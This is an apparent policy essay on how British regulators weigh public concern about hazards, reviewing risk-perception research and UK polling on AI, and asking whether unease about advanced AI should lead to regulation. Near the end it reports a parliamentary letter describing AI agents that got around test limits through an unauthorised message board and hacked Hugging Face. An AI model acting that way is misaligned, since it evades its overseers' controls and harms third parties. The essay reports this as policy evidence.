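Suppose people are alarmed about another hazard, and a measure that would reassure them and prevent 25 deaths costs £100 million. The department should first look for a cheaper way to address the concern, such as better information or a bigger role for the public in the decision. If only the expensive measure will reassure people, the department may ask them whether it is worth the money and tell them what else the money could do. For example, if other schemes could prevent deaths for £1.5 million each, £100 million would prevent about 67. If people still seem to accept the cost, HM Treasury says their concern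 may be a legitimate reason to spend the money. The department should then review the decision from time to time, because opinion can change.

This procedure lets people consider the trade-off that the studies of dread and blame on the railways did not present. But the Treasury added that judging whether a concern is valid is mainly a matter for people who can measure cause, effect and probability. That is sensible for a claim that a mast causes headaches, but less so when people object that tenants run a risk so that their landlord can save money. Their objection is about fairness, which is one of the Treasury's own six indicators and a subject on which toxicologists and statisticians have no special authority.

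### Does following public fear cost lives?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in "Probability Neglect" (2002) that strong emotions make people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at a 99% chance. The amount rose by only about 43%, although the shock was 99 times as likely.

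A regulator that acts on such fears will spend too much on frightening, improbable hazards and have less left for common ones. But people also ignore the size of a risk for reasons other than emotion. Many did so in the 1982 road safety survey, although nobody had tried to frighten them.

Spackman describes an American case in which a popular safety measure might have killed more people than it saved. Airlines let children under two travel free on a parent's lap. One such child died in a survivable crash in 1989, and another died in 1994. The aviation regulator had resisted requiring safety seats because some families would drive to avoid buying an extra ticket, and driving is more dangerous. It later endorsed the requirement. The doctor T. B. Newman and colleagues estimated that total deaths would rise if more than 5–10% of the families drove instead. Even with no extra road deaths, and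 at only $200 a seat, the rule would cost $1.3 billion per death prevented.

A congressman from the district where the 1989 crash happened asked how many more children had to die to satisfy the regulator's "ghoulish cost-benefit ratio". If children died on the road because their parents could not afford the fare and drove instead, their deaths would be just as real, but nobody would connect them with the rule. Even so, Newman wrote that after reading the testimony about the crash, he understood how rational people could support the rule.

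Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who developed the rating studies that HSE cited, gave the best-known reply to the claim that public fear comes only from getting the numbers wrong. Mansfield describes a 1980 study in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how many deaths various activities caused each year. People guessed too high for small risks and too low for large ones, but they ranked the activities in roughly the same order as experts did. However, their estimates correlated only weakly or moderately with their level of concern. Slovic and colleagues concluded that lay people "incorporate other considerations besides annual fatalities into their concept of risk". If so, giving people the right figures would not remove their concern. Slovic later argued, in "Perception of Risk" (1987), that public attitudes contain wisdom as well as error because they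 reflect legitimate matters that experts tend to leave out.

The 1980 test shows that people consider something besides deaths, but it doesn't show that everything they consider deserves weight. Unfairness may be a good reason to treat two equal risks differently, but having seen one of them on television last night is not. The test also found factual errors, which matter for spending even if people rank hazards correctly. Someone who knows that road accidents kill more people than train accidents may not know that they kill many times more.

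A regulator that accepts the values Slovic had in mind must still decide how much extra to spend. Spackman thought informed people might well want to spend more on train protection, as a symbol of the kind of society they live in. But he doubted that they would support multiplying the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) by more than two or three if they knew how many other lives the money could save. Even tripling the VPF would not have justified the warning system the government required. Spackman's multiple is a guess, and he called for research to test it. Still, it is hard to imagine a multiple that would justify the rule on aircraft seats, especially if the rule caused more children to die on the roads.

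### Culture and error

In 2006 Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and John Gastil attacked Sunstein directly in "Fear of Democracy", a review of his book *Laws of Fear*. Sunstein had proposed in the book that expert agencies that weigh costs against benefits should have more influence. The reviewers thought he had misunderstood where people's fears come from. In their surveys, people's beliefs about danger depended heavily on how they thought society should work, such as whether they preferred equality to hierarchy or individual freedom to solidarity.

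In the American debate over guns, for example, people who value self-reliance and traditional authority tend to worry that gun control will leave innocent people defenceless, while those who value equality and solidarity tend to worry more about shootings and accidents. Each group believes the evidence is on its side. Kahan and colleagues concluded that an argument about risk is often an argument about how people should live. Leaving the decision to experts would then settle that question without anyone acknowledging it.

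Sunstein answered in "Misfearing", published in the same journal. He accepted that culture influences what people fear, but thought it did so largely by causing mistakes. People copy the beliefs of those around them and more readily believe claims that suit their politics. Whether a gun makes a household safer is a factual question whose answer does not depend on the owner's views on equality. Sunstein thought a democratic government should respond to citizens' values but had no duty to act on their factual errors.

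Sunstein is right that a cultural explanation for a belief does not make it true. The people who burned phone masts in 2020 may have had a consistent outlook on government and big business, but 5G did not cause Covid-19. His distinction is harder to apply when the experts' figures also depend on values. HM Treasury listed several value-based assumptions in its methods. Analysts treat everyone at risk as having an average income and age, and assume that benefits to different people can be added together. The health service's usual measure, the quality-adjusted life year, counts a year of healthy life equally for everyone, so a treatment for older people may score badly because they have fewer years left to gain. The Treasury asked officials to state these assumptions openly because changing them could change the conclusions.

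A citizen who objects to one of these assumptions has not made a factual error. But if fear expresses a view of how to live, as Kahan argues, a regulator that acts on the majority's fears may impose the majority's way of life on everyone else. HSE avoided this with nuclear power by leaving Parliament to decide whether Britain should have it.

### A public that disagrees with itself

HSE had met a similar argument in Britain. It commissioned a single study of societal concerns from two pairs of researchers, but they disagreed so much that it published separate reports in 2002. In one, *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, John Adams, an original board member of Friends of the Earth in the early 1970s, and Michael Thompson, a social anthropologist, argued that "society" consists of groups whose concerns commonly conflict, so HSE could not satisfy all of them at once.

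Spackman sets out the theory behind Adams and Thompson's report. They divided people into four types. Individualists would mostly leave matters to the market. Egalitarians, mainly meaning environmental groups, worry about what industry will do to everyone else. Hierarchists trust the authorities, and fatalists stay out of the argument. The four types can agree about the danger of climbing a tree, which anyone can see, and usually about cholera, which science has explained. They disagree most about what Adams and Thompson called "virtual" risks, such as mobile phones, where scientists are divided or admit they do not know, and people rely on their own assumptions instead.

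Adams and Thompson concluded that HSE should stop looking for a single best answer and abandon cost-benefit analysis. They thought cost-benefit analysis served only one of the four outlooks, and they wanted HSE to become a "clumsy institution" that listens to all four. They expected policy to depend on which participants could tell the most persuasive story.

Their argument exposes a weakness in both scoring systems, which is that an average can hide disagreement. If half a focus group gives a hazard 7 for dread and the other half gives it 1, the average is 4. A group in which everyone is mildly uneasy would also average 4, but a regulator would need to treat the two groups differently. Mansfield suggested running the model again with each set of scores when a group disagreed, and the Treasury told officials to record positions that people could not reconcile. Both approaches preserve the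 disagreement but do not settle it.

Spackman agreed with Adams and Thompson about consultation and about the danger of considering only what might go wrong, which they had illustrated with centres that no longer let children handle reptiles because of rules on hand-washing. But he thought their main proposal would leave HSE with no way to decide, because after listening to all four groups it would still need some principle about what the public interest is. He called policy by storytelling "a lobby group view of the world". The story of a baby killed in a plane crash will nearly always be more moving than an estimate of how many families would drive instead.

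Spackman also thought few analysts held the views that Adams and Thompson attacked, namely that every concern has a price and that a decision is irrational unless somebody has calculated that price. He saw little in common between climate change, which Adams and Thompson called a typical issue, and HSE's work, which deals with hazards such as exploding gas mains that almost everyone opposes, whatever their world view.

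This rebuttal is convincing for most of what HSE regulates, but less so for genetically modified crops, where Spackman himself saw a conflict between ethical outlooks. The government's own approach does not resolve such conflicts either. In *The principles of managing risks to the public*, published in 2003, the government promised to involve the people affected throughout and to balance conflicting views in the way that best served the wider public interest, but officials still had to work out what that interest was.

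### Who starts a scare?

Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen were more worried about manipulation. In *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* (2002), they identified twelve kinds of societal concern and thought some much more legitimate than others. They advised HSE to investigate the motives behind a concern and to guard against businesses, politicians and campaign groups that exploit it. In *Societal concerns and risk decisions* (2006), they added that such concerns do not necessarily begin with the public.

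Opinion polls can help a campaign group present its own aims as the public's. In 2003 the BBC ran the headline "Britons urge tighter meat imports", based on a poll commissioned by a coalition of animal welfare bodies. In the poll, 91% of respondents wanted urgent government action on illegal imports. The problem may well have deserved attention, but hardly anyone would tell a pollster that action against something illegal isn't urgent, so the result is weak evidence of how much people cared.

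Businesses can exploit concern too. Spackman thought the programme to replace iron gas mains was clearly, in part, a case of a monopoly using the fear of explosions to win approval for a huge investment that its customers would pay for. The evidence is mixed, because it was HSE that insisted on going faster, and Spackman accepted that the unknown condition of the pipes was also a real reason for the programme.

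To help HSE decide which concerns to take seriously, Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen distinguished three kinds of "prejudice", by which they meant a judgement that people bring with them to an argument:

- A necessary prejudice is one that nobody can do without, such as the expectation that heavy objects fall.
- A reasoned prejudice comes from reflecting on evidence or values, and the person who holds it is willing to defend it and to change it.
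- A blinkered prejudice is one that a person treats as objectively true however strong the arguments against it.

Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen thought risk managers should listen only to the first two. Spackman objected that people will disagree about which is which. A supporter of GM crops may regard opposition to them as blinkered, while an opponent thinks the same of the supporter's faith in technology. The official who must choose between them also has prejudices. Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen replied that a regulator should state its biases openly and change them in response to good arguments.

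A campaigner's motive is also a poor guide to whether they are right. The parents who demanded licences for activity centres had an obvious personal motive, but they were right that the centre at Lyme Bay had been dangerously run. Spackman's rule of weighing the evidence and disregarding the motive therefore seems better. Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen also want regulators to hear from everyone with a stake in the decision, especially those who will have to pay. Gas customers, for example, had far less reason to organise than the families of people killed in an explosion.

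### The House of Lords on passing opinion

In May 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, gave a speech about risk that, according to The Independent, led to many inquiries, including one by the House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs. In its report, *Government policy on the management of risk* (2006), the committee urged the government to base its decisions on sound evidence and not to give undue influence to transitory or exaggerated opinions, whether from the media or from vested interests.

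HSE had warned in 2001 against regulating in response to a passing change in values. The Lords committee considered why officials might do so anyway. According to *Managing your risk appetite*, a government guide, it was concerned that public sector systems of reward and assessment may emphasise the harm from failure over the gains from success, and so encourage too much caution. Telling officials to ignore passing opinion is unlikely to help much unless those incentives change too.

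The Better Regulation Commission's *Public risk* (2008) proposed a Risk and Regulation Advisory Council to try to change the culture of policy-making. In 2009 the council published reports by David Ball and colleagues on the role of experts, insurers, standard-setters and the courts in public risk. The council had therefore partly shifted its attention from ordinary people's fears to the organisations that respond to them.

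HSE has kept its 2001 principles. An article in Science in Parliament (2025) restates the case for tolerating some risk, but acknowledges that the idea is hard to discuss outside technical circles, partly because the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

### Telling a considered view from a panic

None of these authors offers a complete procedure for deciding which public concerns should count, but together their proposals amount to six questions a regulator could ask.

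| Question | How to find out | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people consulted resemble the public? | Use a representative sample, not volunteers or press coverage | Spackman; Elliott and Taig |
| Does the concern survive a proper discussion? | Ask people how worried they are before and after they examine the issue | HM Treasury |
| Do people accept the cost? | Show them what else the money could do | HM Treasury |
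| Will they defend the view and consider changing it? | Ask for their reasons and present the opposing case | Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen |
| Who gains if the regulator acts, and who pays? | Investigate motives and consult those who will pay | Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen |
| Does the concern last? | Ask again later and review the decision | HM Treasury; Mansfield |

Survey wording can make sensible people look irrational. HM Treasury cites an American question about how likely a person was to catch the AIDS virus from "sharing plates, forks, or glasses" with someone who had AIDS. When Baruch Fischhoff asked people how they interpreted the question, some 39% had imagined sharing once, 20% several times and 28% routinely. Two people with the same beliefs about the virus could therefore give different answers.

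HSE's *Perceptions of and trust in the Health and Safety Executive* describes a research method that reduces this problem. The researchers first asked people open-ended questions about what mattered to them, then used the answers to design a survey of a larger sample. This takes longer than an ordinary poll, but it makes researchers less likely to measure a concern they invented themselves.

Discussion creates a different problem because, after two days of evidence, the members of a citizens' jury may know much more about train protection than their neighbours do. Their conclusions may be a good guide to what an informed public would want, but most of the public has not heard the evidence and may be furious with the result. Spackman thought regulators should aim for the informed view, but noted that the field had no widely accepted framework of best practice for finding it. Elliott and Taig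 mentioned citizens' juries, while Spackman liked the rigour of multi-criteria analysis, in which people agree how much weight to give each aim and then score every option against those aims. Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen preferred a technique that makes each side's assumptions explicit.

A regulator should apply the fourth question carefully to moral objections, because field trials cannot answer them. Someone who thinks it is wrong to redesign living things may have thought about it for years and have an answer to every counter-argument. Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen allowed for views that rest on values as well as evidence. The regulator should therefore ask whether people will defend and reconsider their objection, without requiring that new data be able to overturn it.

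For the rule on aircraft seats, researchers could first ask a representative sample of parents whether babies should have their own seats, and most would probably say yes. They could then explain that the rule would cost $1.3 billion for each death it prevented and might cause more deaths on the roads, and ask again. If support fell sharply, the regulator would have good evidence that the original demand was a reaction to a terrible story. If most parents still wanted the rule, the regulator would have to find out why, because some might not believe the estimate.

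Such research takes months, and ministers may have to respond to an accident within days. They can adopt a temporary measure while the research continues, and for this reason the Treasury advised departments to review expensive precautions regularly. Britain's advice on children's phone calls had no end point. A temporary measure therefore needs, from the start, a review date and a statement of what evidence would justify ending it.

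## What the British public fears about advanced AI

Several British surveys of attitudes to AI have used large random samples, so a regulator can see what the wider public thinks, not only what campaigners say. But most cover AI in general, from voice assistants to medical scans, and few include questions about advanced AI.

### More doubt than in 2023

In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed 3,510 adults in Great Britain. It first gave them a definition of AI, with examples including Alexa, ChatGPT and self-driving vehicles. 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the opposite, and 43% thought the two were equal.

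| View of AI | November 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It brings more risks than benefits | 26% | 38% |
| Don't know whether risks or benefits are greater | 12% | 5% |
| It will benefit me | 38% | 36% |
| It will not benefit me | 14% | 27% |

The share expecting to benefit hardly changed, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%, so the net increase in sceptics came from people who had been neutral. ONS added self-driving vehicles to its examples of AI in late 2024, which may have made AI sound a little more dangerous. But the share expecting no benefit rose by seven percentage points after August 2025, when the definition did not change.

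When ONS asked how AI could harm their own lives, 81% of people said it could make fake news or information hard to recognise, 77% mentioned the use of their data without consent, and 63% mentioned a higher chance of cybercrime. None of these is a fear of death or injury. About 41% thought AI could not improve their lives at all. The benefits people chose most often were better access to learning (29%) and an easier job (25%).

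People are more positive about particular uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint project with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 about eight such uses. Of those surveyed, 91% saw benefits in facial recognition for policing, 86% in using AI to assess cancer risk from a scan, and 63% in large language models such as ChatGPT. Driverless cars concerned the most people (75%).

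Concern also seems to have grown. Six of the eight uses of AI had been in the 2022/23 survey, when people saw more benefit than concern in five of them. They now saw more benefit than concern in only three. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the two samples differed, so the change only suggests a trend.

The government's science and technology department, DSIT, runs its own tracker survey and published the fourth wave in December 2024 as *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). More than 5,000 people took part, according to Trendall's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (2024). The department concluded that perceptions were "dominated by concerns", but opinion was split on whether AI would be good or bad overall.

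### Is AI a threat to humanity?

In December 2025 YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults online and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. In October 2026 Censuswide surveyed 2,000 UK adults, and only 19% called AI a threat to humanity, according to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026).

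Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in ten months, especially as other surveys show worry increasing. The difference in wording is a better explanation. YouGov's respondents could say they were "somewhat concerned" about something that might happen one day, whereas Censuswide counted people who called AI a threat. A regulator who wants to know how many Britons fear a catastrophe could cite a real poll for either a fifth or three-quarters.

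Polls on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, have the same problem. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on superintelligence, commissioned a poll from YouGov. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% of people favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. People who want slower, more careful work and people who want none at all could both agree with that. A more direct question got less support. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60% of a sample of 2,344 adults backed a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans.

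Even 60% is a large majority for prohibiting a technology. But a campaign group chose the question, and AI does not seem to be among most people's main concerns. When the ONS asked about the most important issues facing the country in June 2026, AI was not among the eight most common issues it listed, which ranged from the cost of living (88%) to housing (52%). Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Britons about risks to humanity's survival, concluded that AI was "not a wholly niche issue" but worried people substantially less than nuclear weapons or the climate.

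Some concern about AI may be recorded under other issues, such as employment. The share of people who named employment as an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. ONS does not report why, and a weak job market would also raise the share.

### Support for regulation

Nearly every poll finds strong support for regulating AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with it, up from 62% two years earlier. Some 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not just companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the institute's later polling, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

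These questions are easy to agree with. Hardly anybody wants a seriously harmful product to stay on sale, just as hardly anybody was content with illegal meat imports. It is also easy to agree that developers should prove their systems are safe before release, as 87% did in the ControlAI poll. British safety law usually requires only what is reasonably practicable, and respondents who wanted proof may not have had that limit in mind.

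ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that, in a survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development. This is lower than the figures near 90%, though the questions also differed in other ways. It is still the most useful of these results because people accepted slower development in return for regulation. However, the survey did not specify what the delay might mean, such as a cancer treatment arriving two years later, so it only partly meets the Treasury's test of showing people what they would give up.

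Trust in the industry also depends on the question. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's December 2025 polling, 44% trusted technology companies, according to mr-branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). In the ControlAI poll, only 9% trusted the companies' chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation. These answers are consistent, since people may trust a company to run an email service but not to write the rules for its own products. However, 58% in the 2024 survey thought developers should be among those most responsible for safe use. The same share chose an independent regulator, and people under 45 chose developers more often than a regulator.

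Public trust in the government is much less clear. People may want the state to have a power and still doubt that it will use it well. Half the public felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% felt that they did.

### One total, several fears

The ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits. Their reasons must differ, though, because 49% of people aged 30 to 49 thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over. Of the older group, 63% thought AI could not improve their lives, but they were also the most willing to trust it with medical diagnosis and treatment.

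AI's effect on work is probably the most widespread serious fear. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) draws on polling by Opinium in April 2026. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten people expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, half thought its impact would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five thought it would create civil unrest. A safety regulator could do little about unemployment, and HSE would presumably leave it to politicians, as it does an airport's effect on house prices. Civil unrest is closer to what HSE meant by a threat to society.

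Concern also varies with ethnicity and income. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39% of the public was concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Both groups were also more worried about false accusations. People on low incomes were more likely to think their concerns outweighed the benefits of a given use of AI, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and digital skills.

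Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) describe in their British Social Attitudes chapter how political views affect which risks and benefits people see in AI. Yet NatCen, the research centre that ran the fieldwork, reports that about seven in ten people across the political spectrum said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. People agree less on specific measures. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?*, 47% supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. More than half of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters were in favour, but Reform UK voters split 34% to 31%.

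Warnings of catastrophe do not seem to reduce these everyday worries. The University of Zurich describes an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) in which people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its present harms. So a regulator cannot assume that people who fear one kind of harm no longer care about the other.

### Does familiarity calm people?

HSE observed in 2001 that familiar hazards seldom cause societal concern, so worry about AI might fade as people get used to it. A comparison of users and non-users at a single point in time gives this some support. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, surveyed 3,727 UK adults in early summer 2025. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reports that more than half of those who did not use AI saw it as a risk, compared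 with a quarter of regular users.

Using AI may have reassured those people, or people who already liked AI may have been more willing to try it. The trend over time favours the second explanation. In 2024 Britons were more optimistic than not, and curiosity was the emotion they reported most often, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024). By October 2026 half the public used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, yet worry had risen. If using AI strongly reassured people, worry should have fallen. Something else, most obviously news coverage, may have frightened people more than use reassured them. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, in a week of public warnings about the technology.

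Most people bought a mobile phone and stopped worrying, but many AI users remain wary. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, July 2026) reported that 42% deliberately restricted their use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

### Dread, novelty and control

Writers on AI often assume that it would score badly on psychometric scales such as dread and control. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), for instance, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. The paper takes that description from theory, and its data come from an American survey that sorted people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits.

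PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* summarises another study, which covers how people weigh risks against benefits in many uses of AI, from healthcare to warfare. The study can help a regulator decide which uses to look at first. To find out whether the British public dreads advanced AI as much as a nuclear reactor or as little as a bicycle, researchers would need to ask a British sample to rate all three on the same scale.

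The British surveys give only indirect evidence of dread and novelty. ITPro reports that 41% of respondents told the King's researchers they were afraid of AI, but they may have been afraid of losing their jobs. Novelty is harder to assess, because people may use a chatbot every week and still find a system that could outwit its developers unfamiliar. The Stewart group found a similar contrast between mobile phones and masts.

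People also have control over some uses of AI but not others. They can decide not to use a chatbot, and many do, but they can't choose what an employer, a benefits office or a laboratory in California does with AI. In the 2024 survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affected their lives. Only 18% had heard of its use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, so some people may be assessed this way without knowing it.

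### What happens after people hear more

None of the British polls described so far gave people balanced evidence and time to discuss it before asking them again. The Ada Lovelace Institute convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council, which reported in 2021, but it considered technology such as facial recognition.

The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is American. It compares the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points. Most people (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

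This counts against the idea that fear of AI is a reflex that disappears when people learn more, but it does not show that learning more makes their estimates more accurate. Before the event, newcomers to the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who knew a lot about it. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher. If they had only been learning facts that the others already knew, their estimates should have stayed close to the others'. The event may have persuaded them with arguments that better-informed people had already heard and discounted. Attendees had also chosen to come, and a university audience in Massachusetts does not represent the British public well.

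### Comparison with the framework's list

The British results match some of the features on HSE's 2001 list much better than others. The table adds distrust, which HSE discussed separately.

| Feature | Nearest British evidence | What the figures do not show |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths in one event | 75% are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, or 19% on different wording | Whether people expect mass deaths, and how likely they think them |
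| Difficulty of judging the threat | 81% say AI could make fake information hard to recognise | Whether people feel able to judge the danger from advanced AI |
| Vulnerable groups | 67% want tighter limits on children's use of AI | Whether the worry extends beyond products that children use |
| Uneven risks and benefits | People on low incomes see less net benefit | Who people think would gain or lose from advanced AI |
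| Effects on later generations | Many worry about young people's first jobs | Any concern for people not yet born |
| Distrust | 9% trust technology chief executives on regulation | Whether people trust the government to control advanced AI |

The figure on children comes from Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025. This figure fits the lasting wish for independent checks that kept outdoor activity centres under licence. There is also good evidence of concern about unfairness, both in direct answers and in differences between groups. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that people in lower socioeconomic groups are more likely to think AI reinforces inequality.

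Evidence about public fears is most limited where advanced AI differs most from a chatbot. Someone who agrees that AI is a "threat to humanity" might fear extinction, or might expect people to become lonely, idle or easy to deceive. A better survey would describe a specific event, such as an attack with a weapon that AI had helped to design, and ask people how likely they thought it was and how much they would blame the authorities if it happened.

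The question about blame matters because HSE defined societal concerns by how a disaster would affect trust in institutions. How people feel now is an uncertain guide to how they would react after one. People seldom thought about gas mains before an explosion, and many who now use AI every week without much anxiety could be furious if it killed people and ministers had ignored warnings.

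## Whether unease about advanced AI should trigger regulation

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. He said the warning came from talks with government scientists, the heads of AI companies and other leaders. Many people in Britain were already uneasy about AI, and HSE's 2001 framework allows a government to treat unease as a reason to regulate. Whether it should do so here depends on what the unease is evidence of.

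### British policy in December 2026

Britain has no law written for the most capable AI models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests these models and studies their risks. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, points out that AISI is not a regulator. AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about an incident, or getting a company to act when they disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy. Among them, nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, and ministers lack powers to stop a model being deployed.

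HSE can do little to fill these gaps. It deals with AI that affects safety at work or endangers other people through somebody's work, such as software that controls a crane. The duty to protect the public in the 1974 Act might also cover an AI laboratory whose experiments put people in danger, but an inspector would have no agreed good practice to judge it against. HSE noted in 2001 that people may press it to take the lead simply because no other part of government has the necessary powers, an issue that it said had come up with activities such as golf courses and pop concerts.

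The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a new law in September. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the existing law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not commit to legislating when he wrote to another committee that month, saying the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

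Burnham's proposal is international. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly
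- independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it

AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham the day before he spoke, and he read MPs two passages from its letter. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained highly uncertain. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes another passage, in which AISI said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

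The four guardrails would keep people informed and, if all went well, reassure them, but they set no limit on acceptable risk and give the public no say in whether companies should build more capable systems.

### Can HSE's limits apply to AI?

Researchers who compare AI with older industries have borrowed numerical risk limits like HSE's more often than its idea of societal concerns. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace society's accepted risk limits to Cold War risk analyses, including those for nuclear systems. They observe that governments have not agreed on such limits for AI, and argue that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation.

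A limit fixed in advance would make it harder for a company to decide, after a worrying test result, that the risk is acceptable. It would also give the company a reason to produce low estimates.

HSE's limits would be simple to apply if anyone knew the probability of harm. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. That is about 1 in 2,000 a year for each person in Britain, five times HSE's upper limit for the public. A second expert thinks the chance over the same period is 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 2 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. The first expert would put a model at the top of HSE's triangle, the second would put the same model at the bottom, and no accident record can show who is right.

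*AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disputes about what risks AI poses, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Osborne and Barez (2026) say in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed.

In the cases HSE used in 2001, the measured risks were low, and people argued about whether to spend more than those risks justified. AI differs mainly in that there is no agreed figure for the risk of it causing a catastrophe, so nobody can say that regulation would go beyond what the risk justifies. The older cases are a better guide to uses of AI that produce ordinary accident statistics, such as driverless cars.

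HSE's precautionary policy fits catastrophic risk better than its policy on societal concerns does. The precautionary policy requires a good reason to expect serious harm. HSE said the reason could be similarity to a known danger, or a sound theory of how the harm would happen, tested by other experts if necessary.

There is some evidence of this kind for AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, describes an incident in July in which several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows that AI agents can evade controls in practice, but whether they could cause mass deaths is still a matter of theory and depends on what later models can do. HSE would not require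 proof that they could. A regulator with good enough reason to expect serious harm should act even if the public is calm.

### Why unease might count

The case for regulating catastrophic AI risk therefore need not depend on public unease. Unease might still affect how strict the rules should be and who should make the decisions.

One reason to count public unease is that companies impose the risk of advanced AI on everyone else. A person can refuse to use a chatbot but cannot opt out of a disaster caused by a model that a company trained in California. HSE found that people want such risks kept low and clearly under control, even when the risks bring benefits.

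The gains are also unevenly shared. Much of the profit would go to the company that builds the most capable model and to its investors, while a serious accident could harm people who had never heard of the company. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought developers had far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that those businesses are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. It also found that the risks to human rights were particularly acute for minority ethnic groups.

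Whether the developers can be trusted is disputed. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said companies had on many occasions not used safeguards on the models they ran internally. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good security reasons to withhold such evidence, but the public cannot check those reasons.

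People also cannot assume that the government is independent. The chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic, and Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

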